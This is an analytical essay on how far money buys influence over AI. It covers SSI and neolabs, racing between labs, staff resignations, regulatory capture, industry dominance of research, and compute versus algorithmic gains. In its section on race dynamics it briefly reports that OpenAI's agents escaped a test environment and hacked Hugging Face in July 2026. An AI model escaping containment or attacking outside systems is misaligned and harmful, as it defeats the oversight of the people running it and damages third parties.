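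*Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects the deal to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. Ten times the assumed $800 million would be $8 billion a year, as much as SSI has raised in total. Either SSI has been using much less research compute than the table's second row allows, or it expects much cheaper compute or much more money. If it has been using less, the gap in 2025 was wider than ten to one.

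SSI had released no research in two years, and its website held little beyond a short mission statement and a recruitment page, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an August article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions about how machines might learn as people do, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail. He has since described the research only as concerning "overlooked aspects" of how the brain works. An investor, Gavin Baker, said in early August that SSI planned to release its first model that month, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

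As far as outsiders can tell, SSI has had almost no influence on research. Secrecy may protect its lead, if it has one, but it rules out the cheap way for a small lab to influence research, which is to publish an idea and let others pay to scale it up. SSI may still produce something important, but that would not clearly show what a small organisation can do alone, because SSI attracts investors through the reputation Sutskever built at Google and OpenAI.

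### Questions with no market

Small teams can also work on problems whose solutions have no ready buyers. Commercial success can pull a large lab away from such problems. According to JNS, OpenAI became more focused on products and revenue after ChatGPT took off, which reportedly left Sutskever's team with fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI. Singh describes two smaller organisations with unusual approaches to safety. Conjecture, a start-up, has investigated systems with deliberately limited abilities that reason in ways people can follow. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a non-profit, is looking for safety mechanisms whose guarantees researchers can analyse before deployment.

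The availability of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weakens Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need frontier systems of their own. According to Epoch AI, abilities that appear in the best models are likely to be widely available in less than a year, so a small team can study the inner workings of a model close to last year's frontier. That is enough for much of the research on how models function, but not for finding new dangers in a model released last week, and a year is a long delay when abilities are growing quickly.

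Staying out of the market does not guarantee useful work either. Of the 29 research-focused start-ups, or "neolabs", that The Economist counted, fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial, but only slightly more than half had published any code. Some of the others may be keeping good ideas to themselves, but outsiders cannot distinguish them from labs that have none.

### Setting norms without selling a model

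An organisation that wants other developers to behave differently needs to convince them, or the governments and customers they answer to. Selling no models can help, because people have one less reason to doubt what an organisation says about developers if it doesn't compete with them. OpenAI, for example, told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI used the figure but allowed for extra error because OpenAI was describing a competitor. Other evidence also gave Epoch AI some reason for caution, since Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only about 42 per cent of OpenAI's.

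Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that many people sharply changed their forecasts in November 2026 after METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks the changes were too large. People may also have responded to the findings more than to METR's independence, so the episode is only weak evidence that having nothing to sell is an advantage.

The main difficulty for an outsider is that it knows less. Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips, a wide range because Epoch is unsure how Google divides its computing power internally. One remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access similar to a lab employee's. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as committing the company to accept such evaluators. But an embedded evaluator needs the lab's consent, so its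 influence depends partly on the company it is supposed to judge.

A small lab also has more freedom to turn down work, or to stop altogether. Sutskever told Patel that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, and that it is nice to be insulated from it. Anthropic, by contrast, has long-term commitments to pay for compute. Mowshowitz notes that it will not deliberately slow its capability gains on its own so that safety work can keep up. It wants the whole industry to slow down together. Some of this reluctance would exist without the commitments, since a lab that slows down alone may lose ground to others, but large bills make stopping harder.

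Freedom to stop is worth something to people who fear what a lab might build, but it does not obviously change what other labs do. If SSI stopped tomorrow, its rivals would lose no customers and have no fewer benchmarks to match, and few outsiders could say what it had given up. SSI also relies on investors instead of customers, and they will presumably want a return at some point. One of them sells chips and gains when labs use more compute. Sutskever gave Patel a practical reason for abandoning the plan to release nothing before superintelligence, saying the work might take a long time.

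His other reason bears more directly on influence. He now thinks that people cannot really imagine powerful AI until they see it, and that reading an essay about AI does not compare with watching a system do something. He expects companies to become much more cautious, and governments and the public to want action, once AI visibly feels powerful. If he is right, a lab that shows nobody its work gives up one of the main ways to change people's minds. Patel added that engineers made aeroplanes and the Linux operating system safer mostly by correcting failures that came up in use. Sutskever replied that even SSI's original plan involved a gradual release, so the two disagree more about what to release first than about whether to release gradually. He also predicted that frontier companies would play a very important part in what happens, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small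 lab loses little influence by staying out of the market.

### Staying at the frontier

Sutskever acknowledged to Patel that much more compute helps a lab build the absolute best system, especially when everyone is working in the same way. SSI's hope of reaching the frontier depends on a different approach, which Sutskever described to associates as a "different mountain to climb".

A small lab that uses familiar methods can try to follow the leaders cheaply. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list several ways to do this. A follower can read publications and pick up rumours, train on the output of stronger models, or study a model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. A lab that learns this way should need fewer experiments, so the final training runs of its released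 models should take up a larger share of its research compute.

They tested this on three companies. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not clearly fit. Without its video model, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, though that figure is probably too low, because the calculation excludes the cost of training that model but not the cost of the research behind it. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

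Following the leading labs is a poor way to gain influence, even if it is cheap. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, less than 3 per cent of what OpenAI spent on it in 2024, but a follower that depends on copying Claude needs somebody else to pay for Claude's development. Cheap followers can still affect the leaders, for example by forcing down their prices, but this does little to make anyone's practices safer.

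### When small means billions

SSI is small beside OpenAI, but the $3 billion it raised in 2025 was more than Anthropic's entire reported cloud bill for 2024, which was $2.5 billion. The 29 neolabs have raised $23 billion, an average of nearly $800 million each. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded, raised $2 billion. Even DeepSeek, which people often cite as proof that a poorer lab can keep up, has sought billions from investors. If one of these companies succeeds, it will show that a lab can manage with a tenth of its rivals' money, but not what an institute with a few million dollars a year can do.

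Pay is one reason the minimum has risen. OpenAI was already losing people to richer employers in its early years, and an institute that cannot offer shares has to rely on its mission, its independence and the interest of the work. The neolabs have drawn well-known researchers away from the large companies, but they used large sums from investors to do it. Even so, Gross, one of SSI's three founders, left for Meta in 2025, soon after SSI had raised $2 billion.

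## The case that the money does harm

Many critics argue that the money frontier labs raise does harm. Some think a well-funded lab makes everyone else go faster, however careful it is itself. Others think the money affects what researchers study and what they feel able to say. Still others object to private companies holding so much influence at all. Critics often make several of these complaints at once, although the complaints call for quite different remedies.

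### Another lab in the race

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and, for the last four months, at Anthropic. In a thread on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

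Coxon also tried to explain why people who fear a technology go on building it. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI have not really taken in what is at stake. Staff at Anthropic have, he wrote, but they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build it first. He thinks a company needs extraordinary confidence that there is no better path before it acts on that belief. His argument challenges the premise that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one group decides. Every lab that enters the race because others are in it gives them another reason to stay.

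Coxon's account is better evidence of Anthropic's reasoning than of its conduct. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would do so later, because a lab under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Neither man offered evidence of how fast OpenAI would be moving if Anthropic had stayed small.

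Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Amodei's second essay, published on 2 December, is more directly about acceleration. Mowshowitz reads the essay as an admission that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which draws other companies into both races. He considers this a bad trade because Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate". He also doubts that what recruits say is a reliable signal. A candidate may praise a practice because he wants to fit in at Anthropic, and the company he turned down will then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits.

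Mowshowitz builds effectively on Amodei's concession that a company can lead a race to the top from second place. If a lab can stay six months behind the leaders on about a sixth of their spending, the rest of a leader's money buys the additional influence over rivals that comes from being in front, and any additional speed this forces on them.

Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but replies that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes people can build AI safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would notice in time that it was wrong. Amodei can, however, point to his recent announcement, reproduced by Common Dreams, that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve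 security and alignment.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, want much more than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. So Lifland would also race in some circumstances, and his main disagreement with Amodei is over whether those circumstances exist yet.

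The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a simple model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In an outcome called "Trust", both players would rather pause but each fears that the other won't. In "Preemption", both race. Coxon's account of Anthropic sounds like Trust, and he is optimistic about agreements between US labs. He thinks they became more feasible after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. In the model, a bigger advantage for the winner leaves less room for a deal that both sides would find rational. Investors who back a lab because they expect the leaders to take most of the value may therefore make a deal harder to reach, even where their money doesn't speed up anyone's research.

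The best evidence of acceleration would be internal documents showing that a rival brought forward a launch or a training run in response to a new Claude model. Delays offer another test. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has now announced its own delay. If rivals slow down when one lab does, the labs are pushing each other along. If they carry on at the same speed, Anthropic probably isn't what drives them, which would weaken the objection but also the hope that one lab's restraint spreads to the others. The right comparison is with a world in which Anthropic's founders stayed at OpenAI, where they would presumably have gone on building models, so the extra speed is the difference between two competing teams and one larger one.

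### What researchers study and say

Meredith Whittaker, who used to run a research group at Google and is now president of the Signal Foundation, made the best-known argument about dependence before ChatGPT existed. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she claimed that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and compute held by a few large companies, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Anyone who wants to do this kind of research therefore needs data and compute that only those companies have. She concluded that the companies can influence the direction of AI, the universities that study it, and what the public knows about the business behind it.

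This can happen without anyone giving orders. A university group that needs a company's chips will tend to pick questions the company is happy to support, and a student who hopes to work there has a reason to soften an unwelcome finding. Whittaker compares the industry's position with the military's earlier influence over research, which in her account served to "punish whistleblowers, chill dissent, and incentivize complacency". She fears that policymakers and the communities AI affects will lose critical research just when they need it most. *Capital and CHI* (2025) makes a related argument about research on how people use computers, which it describes as tightly coupled with capital through "technological capture". The paper is theoretical and explains how capture could operate, but does not establish how much of it there is.

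The labs accept much of Whittaker's premise, and Anthropic relies on it when it argues that some safety research needs frontier models. If Anthropic is right, only the frontier labs and the people they give access to can do that research, which is close to what Whittaker was warning about. Kahn reports that Amodei told his critics in August 2026 that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because of the compute it requires. Amodei said open-weight models solve only part of the problem, since training and running them also takes compute. Whittaker's premise is too strong in one respect, because the transformer was a real change of technique, although it came out of Google.

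The labs' best answer is that they publish unflattering findings and their staff speak freely. Mowshowitz, a critic of their strategy, writes that risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, often reveal things that embarrass the companies. Two serving Anthropic employees publicly endorsed Coxon's posts. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that three researchers, including Coxon, went public with such warnings within a day. If Anthropic had bought its researchers' silence, they would presumably have spoken out less.

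But those warnings are close to what Anthropic's own leaders say, so they are a weak test of whether staff can dissent. Huamani notes that sceptics see talk of extinction as a way to make the products seem all-powerful, an accusation Coxon rejected in advance. Whittaker worries, among other things, that scientific authority lends weight to overblown claims. It would be better evidence against her if a lab's researchers regularly published results that hurt its sales or embarrassed the cloud companies funding it.

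Pay in shares could also keep people quiet. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation, because he left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but criticised it just as harshly. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably with their shares in hand. If money delays criticism, public resignations over safety should cluster just after vesting dates, which someone with access to employment records could check. To test whether money affects research topics, one could compare otherwise similar researchers with and without company money, as studies of funding and citations have started to do.

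### Who should decide

In September 2026 Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, or "pacing the frontier". Dave Karpf, who writes about the politics of technology, believes Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him decide the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but said he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf also argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

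Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan to give evaluators desks inside the labs. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that banks tolerate supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator with the same skills earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there. Matching Anthropic's salaries would probably take money from the same people who fund Anthropic. Karpf compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until a huge fraud came to light.

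So Karpf relies partly on Whittaker's mechanism, in which the people who ought to check a company come to depend on it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* gives specific examples. METR, an evaluator Amodei favours, claims to take no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Family ties don't prove that METR's judgements are lenient, but a billion-dollar contract gives Accenture a good reason to avoid conflict with Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who welcomes embedded evaluators, adds that the labs have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

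Karpf's remedy, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is liability backed by strict enforcement. He expects that companies would slow down if they had to pay whenever their products hacked a website. Amodei replies that he wants binding law too. His September essay had already described regulation covering every US frontier company as the most effective way to pace the field, so Karpf was unfair to present him as trusting the industry to regulate itself. In November Amodei added that new rules should leave existing liability intact, and that a company that obeyed them should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

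Amodei thinks liability is not enough by itself, and he seems to be right. Courts usually act after the damage, and a fine can't deter a company from causing a disaster that would leave nobody to collect it. But Karpf's question about who writes the rules remains, since Amodei drafted these.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, had a similar suspicion, though his politics were opposite. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said it was principally responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that Anthropic had opposed a moratorium on state AI laws and endorsed a major California bill. It also describes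 possible hypocrisy on both sides, since Sacks and some of his White House colleagues came from wealthy technology interests, while Anthropic was raising billions to advance a technology it said it feared.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, stressed how much the company agreed with the administration. In August 2026, after Sacks had repeated the charge, Amodei gave a fuller answer. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Its proposed federal framework covers only developers that train models with more than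 10^25 calculations and meet a size test, such as $500 million in AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

The exemptions answer Sacks's complaint about start-ups fairly well, but they help less once a company grows. Suppose, for illustration, that complying costs every firm above the threshold $50 million a year. A firm with $500 million in revenue would spend 10 per cent of it on compliance, while Anthropic, at its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, would spend less than 0.1 per cent. Any cost that is about the same for every firm takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest firm that has to pay it.

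George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, cited by the New Indian Express, holds that industries as a rule acquire the regulation that governs them. A company might ask for a costly rule because it can gain if the rule costs its rivals more. Karpf observes that Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the new expense would fall mostly on others. Amodei has also proposed making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic would have to wait too, but the delay would still tend to preserve the current ranking of developers, which favors a company near the front.

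Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, accuses Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. Common Dreams reports that he liked Amodei's November essay but said Anthropic's lobbyists had backed only one federal bill. The bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. Bullock believes Anthropic regards the bill as a mistake, but he finds that explanation implausible. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two AI Futures Project researchers, warn of another kind of capture, in which companies continue to act dangerously with official approval.

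Sacks and Bullock can't both be right about what Anthropic wants, though a firm could seek strict rules in one place and weak ones in another. Bullock has proposed a good test, which is to write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. Support would count against Bullock's reading, but it would count against Sacks's only if the bill imposed new costs on Anthropic and spared small firms most of them.

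### Remedies that work against each other

Whittaker's argument suggests that a lab which takes outside money loses some of its freedom, while Karpf thinks the same lab has too much power. Both can be true, since a company can dominate its regulators and still be constrained by its investors. But a remedy for one problem may not fix the other. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its ordinary shareholders that elects most of its board, could protect the company from investors who want it to cut corners. It would do little to address Karpf's concern, because the decisions would still be made by people the public did not choose.

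Coxon's remedy has a similar problem. He wants the labs to agree to slow down, but companies in the same market can't ordinarily agree to limit what they develop, so Amodei's version would need an antitrust waiver. The American Conservative calls the result a cartel. Sacks would prefer to spread the technology among more companies, but to Coxon each of them could join the race.

Events in 2026 suggest that the labs have less power over governments than Karpf's argument implies. In June the White House restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, though Kahn describes this as a temporary limit on foreign users and The Next Web describes it as a worldwide shutdown. In September Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but President Trump rejected it, as Alberto recounts in the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. A lab with enough capital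 can speed up on its own, but to slow the whole field it needs its rivals and at least one government to agree. By December 2026 the labs had not secured that agreement, despite their capital.

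## How far money decides the direction of AI research

Researchers can partly check Whittaker's charge that a few companies steer AI research. Several groups have counted who trains the largest models, who pays for the papers and whose work others cite. Their counts leave little doubt that companies dominate, but they are much weaker evidence that money is the reason.

### Who builds the models

The best-known count is *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, *Science*, 2023), which compares companies and universities on research inputs, such as people and computing power, and on outputs. The share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from about 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021, when its models were on average 29 times the size of academic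 ones. Academic demand for graphics chips on Canada's national research computing platform grew 25-fold after 2013, but the platform could meet only about a fifth of it. Thompson told MIT Sloan that one might worry that academics "would get priced out", and that this was happening.

The newest figure comes from Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 per cent. Universities made one alone and five with companies. The companies' share is a little lower than the 96 per cent that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found, but they counted only the largest models, so the difference doesn't show that the share has fallen.

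Stanford HAI took the 95 models from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. A model can qualify if it advanced the state of the art, is historically significant or is highly cited. Advancing the state of the art usually takes a lot of compute, so the list would lean towards companies even if universities were doing equally important work of other kinds. A new training method that every lab adopts may not appear on it. The count also misses some academic work, because Tsinghua University contributed to four of the 95 models and must have made most of them with partners. The figure is good evidence about who can afford to build leading models, but indirect evidence about who decides what researchers work on.

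### Papers with company money

A company can also influence the field through the papers it pays for. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 for industry funding. They checked the names of frequent funders by hand to compile a list of 216 companies, then used software to match rarer names to that list. Companies funded 0.6 per cent of the papers in 1998, 4 per cent in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022.

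| Who funded the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit bodies | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| No funder named | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The typical company-funded paper has about twice as many citations as the typical publicly funded one. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that earlier research found a similar citation ratio between articles involving private companies and other articles.

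Gnewuch and colleagues also report a wider gap, with 12 per cent of company-funded papers having a high citation impact, against 4 per cent of publicly funded papers and 2 per cent of the rest. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each, and it grows more slowly than the group does. Adding four identical copies of every company-funded paper would therefore lower the percentage without making the typical paper any worse. The publicly funded group is five times as large as the company-funded one, so the medians are a fairer comparison.

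The evidence that company money makes research inward-looking is weak. Company-funded papers cite other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than papers in general do, but publicly funded and unfunded papers cite their own group even more disproportionately. The study's abstract nevertheless describes company-funded work as more insular than unfunded work. Company-funded papers also cite research that is newer by about three months, with an average age of 4.79 years against 5.03 for unfunded papers.

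Gnewuch and colleagues' counts suggest that company money went to topics roughly in proportion to the papers already published on them. Language research made up 31 per cent of company-funded papers and image research 27 per cent, while the conferences devoted to those two fields published about 28 and 27 per cent of all the papers in the sample. Ten fields received 77 per cent of the citations in company-funded papers, compared with 75 per cent for publicly funded papers and 72 per cent for unfunded ones. Gnewuch and colleagues chose those ten fields because company-funded papers cite them most, which raises the company figure relative to the other two. Publicly funded work leaned somewhat more towards theory.

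These categories are too broad to rule out Whittaker's mechanism, since a company could change which questions people ask about language models without changing the number of papers on language. Her worry applies most to research that might criticise the companies. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier study of leading journals, in which 59 per cent of the papers on the ethics and social effects of AI had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Someone would have to compare the conclusions of those papers with those of the rest to find out whether the ties matter.

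None of these studies can show that money caused the extra citations, because companies choose whom they fund and may pick researchers who are already well cited. If those researchers' papers would have had a median of 70 citations without company money, the money raised the median by 16 citations, not 42. Some heavily cited papers also introduce widely used tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and mistakenly conclude that funding explains 13.3 per cent of the variation. The share explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 per cent.

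Counting acknowledgements also probably misses much of the work that Google and Meta do themselves, because a researcher on a company's payroll may have no grant to acknowledge. It misses some gifts of computing time or data too. The dataset ends in 2022, before most of the spending that concerns this debate. Getting closer to cause would require following the same researchers before and after a company starts or stops paying them, or comparing people who narrowly won company grants with those who narrowly missed.

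### Chips and people

According to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, companies dominate because they have better access to data, computing power and skilled people. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about a tenth of the total. Universities have nothing comparable, and even a university group that obtained thousands of chips might lack the engineers to keep them working together.

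Companies also hire academics who might otherwise study them from outside. Hashim wrote in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (June 2026) that the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had left university posts for Google DeepMind and Anthropic's in-house institute, and that two philosophers had joined Google DeepMind. Professors in philosophy, political science and economics at US universities have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

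Hashim suspects that access attracts them even more than pay does. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI that month, argued that decisions inside the companies will matter more to the future of AI than most people realise. If access is the main attraction, a lab could recruit such people on modest salaries, but it would still need capital to have frontier work to show them. Hashim compares the movement to the revolving door between regulators and the firms they police, where people's incentives can shift without anyone noticing. The worry is plausible, but Hashim gives no example of a recruit whose research changed as a result.

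### Meta's money

Meta has spent heavily on AI without becoming one of the leaders in research, so money alone is not enough. In 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026) reports that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. That is about as much as Anthropic had raised in total by late October, although Meta's figure covers the entire company, including the data centres behind its social networks and advertising.

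Meta's results have been poor for the money it has spent. It has made 86 notable models since 2014, second only to Google, but only three in 2025, when OpenAI made 19. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a survey of AI in that year's second quarter, names five companies spending on the scale that cutting-edge models now require and judges that three of them were spending without success. It attributes Meta's failure to dysfunction and constant changes of leadership. Meta described Muse Wonder, released in September 2026, as its first frontier model, in effect admitting that the earlier ones fell short.

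Meta's AI work has apparently improved its advertising, which may be most of what its shareholders want. Meta has also influenced research despite trailing in models. PyTorch shaped how a generation of researchers builds and trains models, and Meta's Llama models gave outsiders powerful systems they could examine in detail. PyTorch may be Meta's most lasting contribution to other people's research. It must have cost a tiny fraction of what Meta now spends in a year, so a much poorer company could probably have made it.

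Second Thoughts calls OpenAI and Anthropic the two companies setting the pace, and both have billions to spend. That fits the idea that a lab needs a lot of money to lead but can easily waste it. Five companies are too few to estimate how much of the difference between them comes from money rather than management, talent or luck.

### Better algorithms or bigger runs

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, that recent gains in what models can do have come mainly from better methods rather than more computing. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

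A run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If it averaged 40 per cent of that, the run would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for nearly four months. The cost is 3.4 per cent of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research and training compute in 2025, and SSI could have paid it several times over.

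Kaplan's figure is Anthropic's claim about itself, and it is incomplete. Anthropic had gone public two weeks earlier and benefits from looking efficient, although the figure also weakens its argument that it needs vast sums. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and he halved his estimate of the hardware involved after Kaplan's post.

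Kaplan supported his argument by comparing pretraining loss with a capability score. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. The capability score combines many tests of the finished model. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the scores for three Claude models.

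| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same as 3.7 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same as 3.7 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same as 3.5 | 140 |

GPT-4.5 was a larger model than o3 and predicted text better, but it scored 12 points lower. OpenAI gained more from improving the later, reinforcement learning stage of training than from building a bigger model. The table shows that two labs with the same budget could get very different results depending on where they spend it. It doesn't show that a lab can do without compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute too. The tests used different settings, and the two companies measure loss on different text, so small differences mean little.

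OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts more weight on pretraining. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), he argued that loss largely describes a wide range of abilities. For example, fluent conversation appeared at a loss of about 0.99, and major results in mathematics at about 0.76. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's loss improved steeply in 2026, and that the company mainly credits its long-term investment in research and compute.

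Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that on this measure GPT-5.2 was hardly ahead of GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. So Kaplan and Pachocki may each be right about a different period. If OpenAI's explanation is correct, the investment took years to improve pretraining, and a lab with less money might have given up on it before then.

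Outside researchers have tried to separate the effects of compute and better software statistically. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* compares the abilities of leading models with the compute used to train them, and attributes improvement that extra compute can't explain to better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 6 × 10^26 operations to train would take 10^26 a year later. Google DeepMind paid for this research, so a frontier lab funded part of the evidence on whether money decides the direction of AI research.

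The estimate depends on knowing how much compute went into each model. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says outsiders have generally overestimated it for Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If they overestimated every model by the same proportion, the yearly rate would not change, but if they overestimated recent models by more than older ones, algorithms have been improving more than sixfold a year.

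### Why research costs more than the final run

A model's final training run can cost far less than the research behind it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI put only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute into the final runs of released models.

An invented budget shows how a lab could arrive at that proportion. Suppose a final run costs $100 million. The lab first tries 300 ideas in runs a hundredth of that size, which costs $300 million. It tests the best 20 at a tenth of full size, for another $200 million. One large run fails and wastes $100 million. The lab also spends $300 million on a bigger model that it never sells, whose output it uses to train the smaller one. The total is $1 billion, of which the final run is 10 per cent.

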